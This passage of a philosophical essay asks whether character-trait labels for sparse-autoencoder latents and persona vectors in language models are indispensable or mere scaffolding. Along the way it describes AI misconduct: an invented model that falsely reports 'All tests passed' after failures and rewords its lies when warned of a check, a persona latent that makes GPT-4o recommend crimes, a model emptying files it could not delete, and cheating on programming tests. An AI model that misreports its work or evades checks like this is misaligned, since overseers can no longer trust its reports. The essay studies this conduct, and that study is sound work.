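measures how strongly token t, by itself, pushes the latent towards being active. The two lists together give a description of the form "these tokens drive it, and it promotes those".

This would help the engineer. If latent 5102 promotes "gorgeous", "exquisite" and "stunning", she knows which words to look for in the essay comments. She would probably also notice that they are all words of praise, though she couldn't read that from the matrices alone. If she ignored this and only counted the listed words, she would miss a comment like "I wouldn't change a thing".

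Token lists probably work worst for the features that have trait labels. In Llama 3.1 8B, many latents in the first few layers have a coherent list of input tokens, and over half of those in the last layer have a coherent list of output tokens. Around layer 11 of 32, fewer than 1% of latents have either kind of list. Coherent lists are also rarer in the middle layers of the Gemma models than at either end. Anthropic found its "sycophantic praise" feature in a middle layer, and OpenAI found its "toxic persona" feature in one too. Their models may differ from Llama and Gemma, but a plausible reason for the pattern is that middle-layer latents can respond to information that earlier layers have computed from a whole passage, which no single token's embedding contains.

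A researcher can instead describe such a latent by its connections to other latents. For example, Liu and Deng identify "key hubs", which attract a large share of attention from several other latents in at least one attention head. When they switched off a key hub, later tokens' attention to its position typically changed 9 to 37 times as much as when they switched off a comparable latent. This is useful information about the mechanism that a trait label wouldn't include.

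However, if the neighbouring latents also have only numbers, the researcher ends up with a wiring diagram. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, doubt that such a diagram would amount to understanding, because biologists have mapped the whole nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* and the map isn't enough to understand the worm. The comparison is a little unfair to interpretability, because researchers can change any connection in a language model and run it again. A complete diagram would let them calculate the effect of any change, but they can already do that by running the model, and having a copy of the model doesn't explain it.

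### Features that nobody had asked for

If some useful features have no everyday name, researchers can sometimes work without one. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* that SAEs are most useful for finding such features. When researchers start with a concept they can name, simpler methods tend to do better. On 113 classification tasks, such as whether a tweet is happy, classifiers that used SAE latents did no better than classifiers that used the model's activations directly. Asking a model to write about a concept worked better than increasing the activation of the corresponding latent.

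SAEs do better when researchers don't choose the concept in advance. In one study, researchers trained an SAE on embeddings of news headlines, selected the latents that predicted how much engagement a headline got, and only then had a language model describe them. OpenAI likewise found latent #10 first and named it afterwards. Researchers studying how a model adds 36 and 59 found one feature for a units digit of 5 and another for sums of roughly 40 plus roughly 50, which together lead to 95. People who do the sum on paper carry the one instead, so they have no word for the second feature.

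This is evidence that some useful features have no ready-made name, but it's weaker than it sounds, because by "unknown" Peng and colleagues mean that nobody specified the concept beforehand. They still identify concepts by describing them in ordinary language, and "roughly 40 plus roughly 50" is a clear description. A feature that nobody could describe would be hard to report by their method.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim cite a project in which researchers extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program that plays better than any human, and taught them to four top grandmasters. The grandmasters could learn these concepts even though they had no names for them.

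Some character features may also have no ordinary word that fits them. OpenAI's "provocative" latent affects both villainy and excessive agreement, so anyone naming it has to stretch the meaning of an existing word or make up a new one.

### Teaching a model a new word

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim recommend making up new words for machine concepts. They start from the premise that humans and machines divide up the world differently, so existing words will mislead people. In 2017, for example, OpenAI found a neuron that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would rather call its concept sentiment_M, with M for "machine", to remind people that it probably differs from human sentiment in unknown ways. A researcher could likewise write "deceptive_M", which would at least discourage readers from treating the latent's activity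 as an accusation of deception.

They also propose a way to teach a model a new word. They add a token w to its vocabulary, give the token an embedding E_w, and write prompts that contain it. Each prompt x comes with a chosen answer y_c, which shows what the word should mean, and a rejected answer y_r, which doesn't. Training then looks for the embedding that minimises

average over the data of L(x, y_c, y_r)

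where the loss L is low when the model finds the chosen answer much likelier than the rejected one. Only E_w changes. Since the rest of the model stays frozen, it behaves exactly as before whenever a prompt doesn't contain the new word.

They tried this with answer length. In their test, Google's Gemma never met the limits in requests such as "Ensure that the response is between 600 and 1000 words". When they replaced "ensure" with a trained token, many more answers did. The token had to convey little, though, because the rest of the sentence was still in English and gave the number of words.

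A second word was for diversity. They asked Gemma to guess a whole number from 1 to 9 and counted how often it found the right one within n attempts. Someone who guesses at random has a chance of

1 − (8/9)ⁿ

which is 69% after ten guesses and over 99% after forty. Gemma nearly always guesses 5 or 7, so even after a hundred attempts its chance was only about 20%. To train the new word, the researchers had a stronger model write several different answers to the same request, then used a later answer as the chosen one and the answer before it as the rejected one. With the new word in the prompt, Gemma's guesses varied much more and it found the number far more often.

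The length and diversity words describe qualities that people wanted from the model, while a third word, good_M, was meant to describe the model's own standard. Gemma wrote several answers to each request and scored them, and the researchers used the highest-scoring answer as the chosen one and the lowest-scoring answer as the rejected one. When they asked for "extremely good_M" answers, Gemma gave them an average score of 3.8 out of 5, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not good_M" answers. Asked for an "extremely not good_M" tiramisu recipe, it refused, saying the recipe might be unsafe. Refusals were often among the answers it scored lowest. A person who wanted a bad recipe would expect too much salt rather than a refusal, so good_M seems to differ from "good".

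For a neologism to replace a character word, people would have to understand it without translating it back. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested how well a model can translate such words. They trained seven words for a small Gemma model, including one for flattery, and asked the model what each word meant. Then they replaced the new word in the prompt with the model's explanation and measured how much of the effect remained. A score of 0% means the answers were no different from the model's usual ones, and 100% means they matched the training examples.

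| Concept | New word | Long explanation | Model's first synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of the word "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 25% |

For flattery, the long explanation in ordinary English worked about as well as the new word. The new word was shorter, but there is no sign that it expressed anything ordinary English couldn't. This isn't surprising, because the researchers used the existing concept of flattery to teach and test the new word. They produced the training answers by asking a language model to flatter the user, and they used a judge model to score the results for flattery.

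High scores don't always mean that the explanation matches the word. The long explanation for wrong answers included instructions to reply with a random word or a string of characters. Such replies are wrong, but they have little in common with a plausible error about the capital of Australia. English can also describe the concept for "like" despite its low score, since the first column of the table does so in six words.

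The synonyms are stranger. For the single-sentence word, Gemma once offered "lack", and asking for "a lack answer" cut its average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median reply from Google's larger Gemini 2.5 Flash from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call "lack" a machine-only synonym, since no English speaker would take it to mean "brief". This is some evidence that models associate words in ways that people don't. But some of the other synonyms may come from the ordinary word the researchers used to start the new word's embedding. They started the words for flattery and for frequent use of "like" from "single". Gemma's synonyms for the first were "unmatched", "unrivaled", "uncommon" and "unique", and for the second "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single".

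In *Concept Tokens* (2026), researchers train a new token only on written definitions of a concept, such as hallucination, the habit of making things up. The token changes the model's behaviour, and telling the model to avoid the concept reduces it. The method still depends on existing words, because somebody had to write the definitions.

An eliminativist would need a word that doesn't come from an old one. She could take a latent known only by its number and train a new word on pairs of answers, using answers with the latent turned up as the chosen ones and ordinary answers as the rejected ones. This would involve no character words. She could then ask the model to explain the new word, and have people who had seen only examples of its use predict its effects in new situations. She would have a real replacement if they predicted well without ever saying "flattering" or "cruel", but only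 an abbreviation if they had to think of the old word before they could predict well.

### Defining a trait by what it does

In 1929, the philosopher Frank Ramsey described a way to state a scientific theory without its theoretical terms. David Lewis later turned it into a method for defining those terms. The method starts from a theory that someone has written out in full, such as this invented one about a model that does programming tasks:

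1. Rewarding a model for convincing reports of success, whether or not they are true, makes it deceitful.
2. When a deceitful model has failed at a task and a user asks how it went, it tends to make a false statement meant to be believed.
3. Telling a model that someone will check its work makes it wary, and a deceitful model makes such statements less often while it is wary.

The trait terms are "deceitful" and "wary". Ramsey would replace them with variables and claim that something fits:

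*There are states X and Y such that rewarding a model for convincing reports of success, whether or not they are true, puts it in X; when a model in X has failed at a task and a user asks how it went, it tends to make a false statement meant to be believed; and telling a model that someone will check its work puts it in Y, and a model in X makes such statements less often while it is in Y.*

If T(deceitful, wary) stands for the original theory, the new version is

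∃X ∃Y T(X, Y)

The rewritten theory contains neither trait word, but it makes every prediction about rewards, questions and statements that the original made. Under Lewis's definition, deceitfulness is then whatever state has the role of X, provided that only one pair of states fits the theory.

The eliminativist has removed only the character word. The new version still claims that one state connects the rewards to the false statements and responds to the threat of a check. If researchers found a set of features and connections that did all this, Lewis would say that they had found out what deceitfulness is in that model. This would reduce the trait to those features and connections. To eliminate the trait, the eliminativist would have to show that nothing plays the part of X, perhaps because the model's false reports about tests and its false reports about searches come from unrelated habits.

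Three sentences are also too few to pick out deceitfulness. An eagerness to please would fit them about as well, since it could also come from rewards for convincing reports and lead to false reports. To rule it out, the writer would have to add sentences based on what she already knows about deceitful people, such as one about what the model does when the truth would please the user more.

The phrase "false statement meant to be believed" also remains. Lewis's method defines new terms using terms people already understand, and one of those here is a term for intention. OpenAI's grader also relied on "intent", whatever anyone called latent #10. The eliminativist could replace "meant to be believed" with a third variable and add a theory of intention. But she can't replace every term, because a theory containing only variables would mean only that some things are related in some way, which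 is true of almost anything.

She could instead describe the inputs and outputs as strings of text. "Has failed at a task" becomes "the log contains FAILED", and "makes a false statement meant to be believed" becomes "writes 'All tests passed' or 'The bug is fixed'". Software can check both replacements. The table shows which of some invented replies to a user's question after a failed test fit each of the two descriptions.

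| Reply | False statement meant to be believed? | On the list of strings? |
|---|---|---|
| "All tests passed." | Yes | Yes |
| "Everything came out green." | Yes | No |
| "Alle Tests bestanden." (the same claim in German) | Yes | No |
| "All tests passed", as a line in a story the user asked for | No | Yes |
| "All tests passed", because the model misread the log | No | Yes |
| "I ran every single test." | No, because it is true | No |

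The string version no longer implies that a model which lies in English will probably lie in German too. The eliminativist can add the German sentence to the list, but the string version gives her no reason to look for it. It also no longer implies that a model which lies about tests may lie about whether it searched an archive, because the two lies need not share any words.

The third sentence of the theory has an even bigger problem. If a model warned about a check switches from "All tests passed" to "Everything came out green", the number of listed strings falls to zero. The warning then counts as a success under the string version, although the model lies as often as before.

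In principle, strings alone are enough to predict any single reply, using a table that gives the probability of every continuation for every input. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, however, the table would need about 10⁴⁷⁰ rows just for inputs that are 100 tokens long. It would also list "All tests passed" and "Alle Tests bestanden" without showing that they are related.

A sensible eliminativist would not go as far as reducing her descriptions to strings. She could use "reports success although the log records a failure", which covers the first three replies, excludes the story and doesn't mention intention. It wrongly includes the model that misread the log, but she can find such cases by asking the model what the log shows. For this one task, then, she can almost do without the concept of deceit. She would need other descriptions for job references and tax returns, and the obvious reason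 to put them all in one theory is that they describe ways of deceiving people.

The last reply in the table shows that removing the trait word had already discarded some of its meaning. "I ran every single test" is true but misleading, so the theory doesn't cover it, although someone who knows what "deceitful" means would expect a deceitful model to say such things. The definition includes only the information about deceit in the three sentences and omits the rest of what people know about it.

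### Finding the same feature in a retrained model

A developer who has retrained a model may want to know whether it is still deceitful. If she doesn't need trait labels, she should be able to match the relevant feature in the old model to one in the new model, by its direction or by when it is active, and conclude from the match that the trait persisted.

Matching is difficult even when the model hasn't changed at all. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, trained several SAEs on the same layer of a vision encoder, a network that turns images into activations. The SAEs differed only in their random starts. Li paired up their features by direction, then removed a feature and, separately, its partner, and compared the changes in the encoder's output. If δ is the first change and δ′ the second, the error is

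ε = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²

and a pair passes if ε is at most 0.25. Across three settings, between 12% and 70% of pairs passed. When Li shuffled the partners, none did. Li also wanted to know whether features that pass keep their names, but the available labels for objects in the images covered too few features to tell.

Two features can point in the same direction and still be active on different parts of an image. Li therefore also compared what the two features add to the activations at their own layer. There, the error works out as

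1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the cosine between the two directions, ρ measures how closely their activity agrees from place to place, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. If two features have identical directions and equal strength (c = r = 1) but ρ is only 0.8, the error is 0.4, and the pair fails. This calculation predicted the results of the full test very well, with mistakes on at most 1.3% of pairs in the first set of test images.

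A feature's direction and activity together are a good guide to its effect as long as the later layers stay the same, as they did for both of Li's edits. In a retrained model, those layers have changed too, and they may respond differently to the same addition.

Crosscoders make it easier to compare two models. A crosscoder is an SAE trained on both models at once. As *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) explains, each of its features has a single activity on a given token but a separate direction in each model. To see which model a feature belongs to, researchers compare the lengths of the two directions:

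R = ‖d_new‖ / (‖d_old‖ + ‖d_new‖)

An R near 0 means that the feature belongs mainly to the old model, near 1 that it belongs mainly to the new one, and 0.5 that they share it. But *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) notes that this measure can be inconsistent and that the training favours shared features, because they help to rebuild both models' activations. The "deceptive" feature might therefore appear to have survived partly because of how crosscoders work. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) uses crosscoders to follow features through successive stages of training but warns against treating the features as ground truth. Even a correct R of 0.5 shows only that the feature is about equally prominent in both models, not that it does the same thing in both.

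Matching can also miss a counterpart. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) computed contrastive vectors for "evil", "sycophantic", "impolite" and "humorous" at many points during the training of OLMo 3, an open model. The method first worked after 0.22% of pretraining, and the vectors from that point had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining. Adding the early vectors to the finished chat model still tended to make its answers more evil or more sycophantic.

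A cosine of 0.3 is well above chance, but researchers who match SAE features often require at least 0.7, the threshold in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026). By that standard, the early and late vectors for "evil" would count as different features. Moskvoretskii and colleagues matched them by the word "evil", knowing that they had computed both from instructions about that trait. They then used a judge model with a rubric for "evil" to confirm that the early vector still worked.

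They repeated the study on another open model, Apertus, whose vectors drifted less overall. Most of the early vectors for impoliteness and sycophancy still worked on the finished model, but the vectors for "evil" from before a certain point in training had almost no effect on it, so less drift evidently doesn't guarantee that a vector will keep working.

"Evil" may not have meant the same thing throughout. The researchers had a judge sort the evil answers used to compute the vectors by motive, and harm done for pleasure became more common early in training. This could be described as the same trait becoming more sadistic or as a somewhat different trait replacing it. The cosine can't distinguish between these descriptions, and both use character words. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), which uses similar vectors to map the traits of open models, leaves to future research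 whether such a map still holds after fine-tuning.

A developer therefore has to check what the matched feature does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old model makes false reports in 20% of cases, and in 5% with its "deceptive" feature switched off. After retraining, she finds a feature that has a cosine similarity of 0.95 to the old one and is active on the same texts. The new model still makes false reports in 20% of cases, but switching off the matched feature reduces this only to 18%, so something else now causes most of the false reports.

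In the everyday sense, the model is as deceitful as before, because it is still disposed to deceive. It can also count as deceitful under Lewis's definition if a new state has taken over X's role. If the developer had looked only at the match, she would have been right that the trait persisted, but for the wrong reason. If retraining had removed the feature completely, she would have concluded that the model had become honest.

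## Scaffolding or indispensable: the arguments

The rival to the scaffolding reading is the indispensability reading, which is that we need concepts of character to state, explain or predict some facts about a model. Philosophers developed most of the arguments on both sides long before language models existed, mostly in debates about human beliefs. Some of these arguments apply easily to character, but others depend on a property of beliefs that traits lack.

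### A theory that might be false

Churchland (1981), in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, argues that the everyday understanding of minds is a theory, and so could be false. It has rough laws, such as that people who hope for something are pleased to discover that it has happened, and we use these laws to explain and predict each other's behaviour. He suspects the theory is so badly wrong that neuroscience will replace it rather than build on it.

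His main complaint is that folk psychology explains very little, and almost nothing about sleep, mental illness, or how a fielder catches a ball on the run. He also thinks it has barely improved since Sophocles and is isolated from the sciences that now form a single account of human beings. Its scope has even shrunk, since people once explained the wind by its anger and the moon by its jealousy.

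The charge of stagnation fits character words well. Theophrastus, a pupil of Aristotle, described a flatterer who hears his patron make a feeble joke and stuffs his cloak into his mouth as if he couldn't stop laughing. Chatbots can flatter users in a similar way, for example by praising a bad poem. Churchland would say that the theory has stood still for 2,300 years, but perhaps it hasn't changed because flatterers haven't changed either.

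Defenders of folk psychology reply that a theory can be incomplete without being false, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports. This seems right for character. Nobody expects the word "obsequious" to explain how a model adds 36 and 59, so failing to explain it doesn't count against the word. The reply doesn't answer Churchland's complaint that folk psychology is cut off from the rest of science. Here language models may differ from people, because researchers have already connected some trait words with directions in a model's activations. If most of those labels survive testing, the complaint has less force against talk of a model's character than it had against talk of human beliefs.

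Many philosophers also defend folk psychology by saying its words name roles rather than mechanisms. Lewis's method, for example, defines deceitfulness as whatever state fits a written-out theory. Churchland answers with a parody. Alchemists said metals shine and melt because of a spirit they called mercury. When chemists introduced atomic explanations, an alchemist could have replied that being "ensouled by mercury" just means being in whatever state makes a thing reflect light and melt when heated, regardless of what its atoms are doing. No discovery about atoms could then have refuted him. He could even have claimed to make gold, in the weak sense of making something that looks and behaves roughly like it.

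The parody shows that this defence can be made for any theory, however bad. It is also a fair warning to developers that rewarding a model for sounding honest may produce only the appearance of honesty. But it doesn't show that trait words fail as the alchemists' categories did. Those categories failed because they grouped substances badly, and researchers can check whether "deceitful" groups acts badly, for example by testing whether models that lie about their code also lie about their searches.

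### Networks with no part for each belief

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, base their argument on how neural networks store information. They claim that folk psychology treats beliefs as separate, meaningful states, each of which can cause an action on one occasion and have no effect on another. In their example, a butler says that he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Inspector Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed and that the train no longer runs, and he concludes that the butler is lying. We assume that there is a fact about which of these two beliefs Clouseau used.

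They then trained a small network, with 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit, to judge 16 sentences such as "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have legs". It learned to output above 0.9 for true sentences and below 0.1 for false ones. But it stored the information about each sentence across many connections, each of which also carried information about many other sentences. No part of the network was the belief that dogs have fur, so it made no sense to ask whether that belief had played a part in a given answer. A second network, trained on the same sentences plus "Fish have eggs", differed from the first in many places, and they could not single out any of these differences as the extra belief.

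Ramsey and colleagues concluded that if human memory works like this, nothing in people's heads corresponds to the everyday idea of a belief. Some critics objected that the networks might store each sentence separately in a way nobody had noticed. Ramsey's group conceded that finding such storage would "seriously undermine" their argument, but thought it was up to the critics to find it.

Sparse autoencoders look rather like what the critics hoped for. Many of their latents have a meaning people can state and an effect researchers can measure. Researchers can also use them to ask a version of the question about Clouseau, by switching off the feature for the hotel, leaving the one for the train on, and seeing whether the model still accuses the butler.

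However, they weaken the premise less than this suggests. A feature usually stands for a concept, such as the Los Angeles Lakers, while a belief is about a whole proposition. A latent's activity also belongs to a single token, and Ramsey and colleagues had already rejected the idea that a belief is a pattern of activity. You have probably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, even when you weren't thinking about it. A network's connections do last, but in their view the connections that produce one pattern can't be separated from those that produce another. SAEs divide up activations rather than connections, so this reply mostly stands. Leask and colleagues also found that dictionaries of different sizes divide the same activations differently, so a researcher can't simply assume that the parts are the model's own.

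Much of this matters less for character than it seems to. We think a man can wake from a nap having forgotten only where he put the car keys, but we don't think he could lose his honesty that way. His honesty might be spread over everything he knows, wants and habitually does, and it would still be correct to call him honest. So a network's lack of separate parts isn't much of a reason to doubt that it has traits. For the same reason, finding a separate "honesty" latent wouldn't be enough to show that it does.

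Another part of the argument does carry over. Countless different networks could store the information that dogs have fur, and Ramsey and colleagues say that these networks have nothing in common that a network scientist could use in a law. If the models we call sycophantic had no internal mechanism in common, "sycophantic" would be a poor category for a science of mechanisms. The evidence is mixed. Lu and colleagues found nearly the same main component for roles in three different models, but OpenAI's "provocative" latent affects both villainy and excessive agreement, which we'd describe with different words. Even a mix of mechanisms might not rule out the category, since the Stanford Encyclopedia notes that psychologists would have to give up memory and inference if they dropped every category with a messy basis.

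### Programs with flattering names

The computer scientist Drew McDermott complained in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976) that programmers gave parts of their programs names like UNDERSTAND and GOAL. His complaint applies to feature labels more directly than anything in Churchland. In a passage that *Wishful mnemonics* (2023) reproduces, he says that a programmer who uses such names may mislead many people, "most prominently himself". McDermott says the programmer should instead call the main loop G0034 and see whether he can convince anyone that G0034 does part of what understanding involves.

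*Truly Part of You*, on Read the Sequences, gives another of McDermott's examples, a program meant to contain the knowledge that happiness is a state of mind. The program consists of an item called HAPPINESS with a link to an item called STATE-OF-MIND. Renaming STATE-OF-MIND to G1073 doesn't change how the program works, but it no longer seems to contain much knowledge about happiness.

Latents from an SAE start out in the condition that McDermott recommended, with a number and no name. Contrastive vectors are closer to what he disliked, because the researcher picks the word first. In both cases readers can run his test on the published findings by putting the number back:

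- "Toxic persona" becomes latent #10. Adding latent #10 to GPT-4o still makes it recommend crimes, so the finding is as striking as before.
- "Guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" becomes, say, latent 4417. The finding is now that latent 4417 was active when Claude Mythos Preview emptied some files that it couldn't delete. Anthropic's worry that the model saw this as morally wrong has disappeared along with the name, which suggests that the name was nearly all the evidence for it.

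Renaming a feature doesn't remove the need for a word to state what the feature explains. The best finding does survive the loss of its label, which seems to support the scaffolding reading, but McDermott wanted the programmer to justify using the word "understanding", not to stop using it. Someone who renames the loop still has to show that it does part of what understanding involves, and he needs the word to say what he is trying to show.

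The scaffolding reading has a better argument in the history of chemistry. When Joseph Priestley isolated oxygen in 1774, he called it "dephlogisticated air" because he thought that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston and that this gas was ordinary air without any. A concept that refers to nothing helped him find, understand and report the gas. Antoine Lavoisier then used the same gas in a theory without phlogiston. The dependence objection has the same form as one a critic could have made at the time, that the new chemistry presupposed phlogiston because some of its best evidence came from people who thought in those terms.

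Lavoisier, though, could state the results as gains and losses of weight, which both sides accepted as facts. An eliminativist about character lacks a comparable way to record a model's conduct, one that needs no character words and still picks out the answers people worry about. Lists of crimes and false statements pick out only some of those answers.

### Dropping traits and keeping beliefs

Some philosophers doubt that even people have characters in the everyday sense. Gilbert Harman, in *Moral Philosophy Meets Social Psychology* (1999), and John Doris, in *Lack of Character* (2002), argue that situations explain human conduct much better than broad traits do. One of their main pieces of evidence is a 1973 experiment in which 40 seminary students walked past a man slumped in a doorway on their way to give a talk. Among those with time to spare, 63% offered help, compared with 10% of those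 in a great hurry.

Doris also draws on a study from the 1920s in which Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal. The average correlation between one kind of test and another was only 0.23, so a child who cheated in a spelling test might well be honest about money. Doris accepts narrow traits, such as honesty in spelling tests, while Harman suspects there may be no such thing as character.

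Neither needs to give up beliefs and desires. The student who hurried past believed that he was late and wanted to be on time. So someone could accept every argument that beliefs are real and still deny that people or models have character traits.

Psychologists have a good reply, which is that a single act is a poor measure of anything. If the average correlation between single tests is r, the correlation one should expect between the averages of two sets of k such tests is

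r_k = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

With r = 0.23 and nine tests in each set, this comes to about 0.73. A child's honesty over nine tests would therefore predict his honesty over another nine well. So traits can still predict averages, but people often use trait words to predict what someone will do on a particular afternoon, and the formula doesn't help with that.

Language models look like an extreme case of what Harman and Doris describe, since a few lines of text can make a polite assistant act like a villain. But researchers can test how broad a model's traits are by putting the same model in ten thousand situations, which is impossible with a human subject. The results so far are mixed. Training GPT-4o on bad advice about cars made its behavior worse in many areas, which suggests a broad trait, but training it to cheat on programming tests had much narrower effects.

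### Patterns that shorten a description

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, gives the best-known argument that everyday psychology describes something real. According to a summary on the website Geometry Matters, he holds that a pattern is really in some data when the data have a shorter description than a complete list of their bits, whether or not anybody has found that description. The summary's example is a 65 KB checkerboard image that compresses to 1 KB without noise. As noise increases, the compressed size rises to 19, 30, 46 and 58 KB, until the last image is all noise and doesn't compress. A pattern can therefore be real despite having many exceptions.

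Dennett applies this to beliefs and desires. If we describe someone as wanting a drink and believing there is beer in the fridge, we can predict with almost no effort where she will go. A physicist who tracked her particles would make fewer mistakes but would need an enormous amount of information. The word "obsequious" similarly helps us predict what a model will do without tracking its billions of weights.

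The same idea gives a way to decide between Doris and his opponents. *The figures here are invented.* A researcher has 1,000 replies from a model, 50 from each of 20 kinds of situation, and has marked each as flattering or not. Listing the marks takes 1,000 bits. If she knows that a proportion p of the replies are flattering, a good code needs on average only

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

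bits for each reply. To be fair, she must also count the bits needed to state the description itself. Let each proportion cost 10 bits, and let it cost 20 bits to say which of two groups each kind of situation belongs to. Model A flatters people 90% of the time in every kind of situation. Model B flatters them 95% of the time in ten kinds, all to do with the user's own work, and 5% of the time in the other ten.

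| Description | Bits for model A | Bits for model B |
|---|---|---|
| None, just a list of the marks | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| One broad trait (a single proportion) | 479 | 1,010 |
| One narrow trait (two groups of situations) | 509 | 326 |
| No trait (a proportion for each kind of situation) | 669 | 486 |

Model A has a broad trait, because "it flatters people" is the shortest description. For model B, that phrase is worse than useless, and the shortest description is the narrow trait "it flatters people about their own work". For a model whose 20 proportions were all different, in no particular order, the last row would be the shortest description. On this view, one can calculate whether models have traits and how broad those traits are.

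But the calculation can't show that character words are indispensable, because the researcher had already used one to mark the replies. An eliminativist would want to start from the raw text and look for an equally short description in other words. Dennett's argument doesn't rule this out. He accepts that two people can find different patterns in the same data, each with its own errors, without either being wrong. McAllister, a philosopher of science, likewise stresses that any body of data contains many patterns, which makes it hard to say which of them matter. So even if flattery is a real pattern in the replies, they may also contain other patterns, and other words may describe them just as well.

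There is also a risk that the reader supplies the pattern. Goedecke imagines a mind-reader who knows German looking into the brain of someone who doesn't. The mind-reader could combine the patterns for the right strings of letters to find a pattern of activity that occurs whenever the person sees a German verb, even though only the mind-reader knows which strings are German verbs.

*Really Real Patterns* (2022) proposes a stricter test that deals with such cases. A system has a pattern to the extent that a short program can faithfully interpret the system as having it. The mind-reader's program fails because it would have to include a German dictionary. Similarly, an activation verbalizer uses everything it learned about guilt to find guilt, so its program is very long. A steering experiment does better, because adding a direction is simple and the researcher can count the results. Goedecke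 advises distrusting any pattern until somebody has strengthened or weakened it and watched the model's behaviour.

### Attitudes, and words that don't depend on the machinery

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) argues that a list of active concepts isn't enough to interpret a model. If the concepts of killing and of humans are both active, the model might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Researchers also need to know the model's attitude to a proposition, because a model that believes that banks often refuse loans to a certain group is very different from one that has this as a goal. Chalmers therefore wants researchers to recover a model's beliefs, goals and probabilities, and eventually to keep a running log of the most relevant ones.

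This is a strong argument against replacing folk psychology with a list of features, and it explains why a "deception" latent is so hard to interpret. But it shows only that such a list leaves out attitudes. Someone who agreed with both Chalmers and Doris could record every belief and goal without mentioning character.

Such a log may not be complete. Two models might both assign a 5% chance to a command deleting the wrong files, and both want to finish the task and keep the files. If one runs the command and the other checks first, we'd call the second more cautious, and caution is neither a belief nor a goal. An economist would record the difference as a stronger preference for not losing files. For one command, that works as well as "cautious". But if the model also double-checks dates, asks before it sends emails and looks up doses, the economist has to record a separate preference each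 time, while "cautious" covers them all. The case for adding traits to attitudes therefore depends on Dennett's question of whether traits shorten the description.

*Three frameworks for AI mentality* distinguishes deep concepts, which require the right machinery, from shallow ones, which mostly don't. This distinction supports a different defence. If a trait word is shallow, no discovery about features can show that a model lacks the trait. Many words are harder to place than "obsequious" or "guilt". "Honest" is probably as shallow as the beliefs and intentions it involves. "Cruel" is shallow if it means disregarding other people's suffering, but looks deep if it means enjoying that suffering. "Brave" may require real fear.

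Churchland would say that calling a word shallow repeats the alchemist's trick. It does protect the word from facts about mechanisms, but not from facts about behaviour. "Obsequious" would still be a bad word for a model whose flattery in one conversation didn't help us predict how it would behave in the next. The protection also limits what the word can explain. If "obsequious" implies nothing about the machinery, then saying that GPT-4o flattered a user because it is obsequious marks the act as typical, but doesn't explain what produced it. We'd still want features to explain that, and in this sense the two accounts don't compete.

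Goedecke offers a more relaxed defence of everyday psychology for models. Critics complain that nobody can say exactly what a belief is, or what "obsequious" corresponds to inside a model. He replies that nobody can define "chair" in a way that includes every chair and excludes everything else people sit on, or say what "obsequious" corresponds to in a human brain. We use these words anyway because they are useful. This seems right, but it shows only that we may use the words, and an eliminativist could agree while waiting for better ones.

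*The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition*, an essay in memory of Dennett, goes much further. It claims that for questions about how models reason, "there is no other option but to employ the mental vocabulary", mainly because models now produce text that is hard to tell from a person's, so describing their design or hardware does little to predict what they will write. The essay openly moves from the fact that researchers talk this way to the claim that they should. But if these two older kinds of description don't work well, that is weak evidence that no new kind will.

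Readers of the essay raised a more interesting objection in the comments. People say that a thermostat "wants" to keep a room warm, but hardly anyone expects it to make long-term plans, as they might expect of a human who wants something. If the same happens with language models, people may keep using "wants" and "cautious" but drop many of the expectations those words now carry.

### What a model learned from reading about people

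Another argument for indispensability applies only to systems trained on human writing:

1. A language model learns to predict human writing, much of which is about people and their characters.
2. To predict it well, the model has to represent those characters' traits.
3. The model uses the same representations when it writes its own answers.
4. An account of the model's mechanism has to say what its parts represent.
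5. So the account can't do without character concepts.

Churchland could hope that neuroscience would find categories unlike those of Sophocles, because a brain doesn't develop its basic machinery by reading plays. A language model does develop its machinery from text, including the plays of Sophocles. The second premise is plausible, since it's hard to predict what a liar in a novel will tell the police without keeping track of the fact that he is a liar. OpenAI's latent #10 is good evidence for the third, since it responds to villains' words in the training data and also makes GPT-4o answer like a villain.

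The fifth step of the argument needs care. A historian writing about a seventeenth-century witch-hunter has to use the concept of a witch to explain why he searched an old woman's skin for marks, even though there were no witches. In the same way, an account of a model may have to mention deceit to describe what the model represents, even if the model isn't deceitful. The argument supports reading a label as the name of a concept that the model represents, but leaves open whether the label also names a trait that the model has.

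Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), find a similar gap for beliefs and desires, which require both representations of the world and stable dispositions to act. They think there is quite strong evidence that language models have the representations, but inconclusive evidence that they have the dispositions. They add that the question of representation is mainly about the language model, while the question of dispositions is mainly about the chatbot that a company builds on it. Traits are dispositions, so by this reasoning a "deception" latent belongs to the language model, while any deceitfulness would belong to the chatbot.

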